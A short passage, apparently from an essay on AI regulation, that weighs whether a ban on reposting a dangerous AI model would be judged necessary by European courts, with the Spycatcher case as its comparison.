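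A lawyer for someone who reposted Model X would surely cite *Spycatcher*. The government could answer that a secret loses its value once anyone can read it, while each new copy of a dangerous tool lets another person use it. This is a good answer if the ban noticeably reduces the number of users. But if everyone in the country can still get Model X in an afternoon, European judges would have little reason to call the ban necessary.
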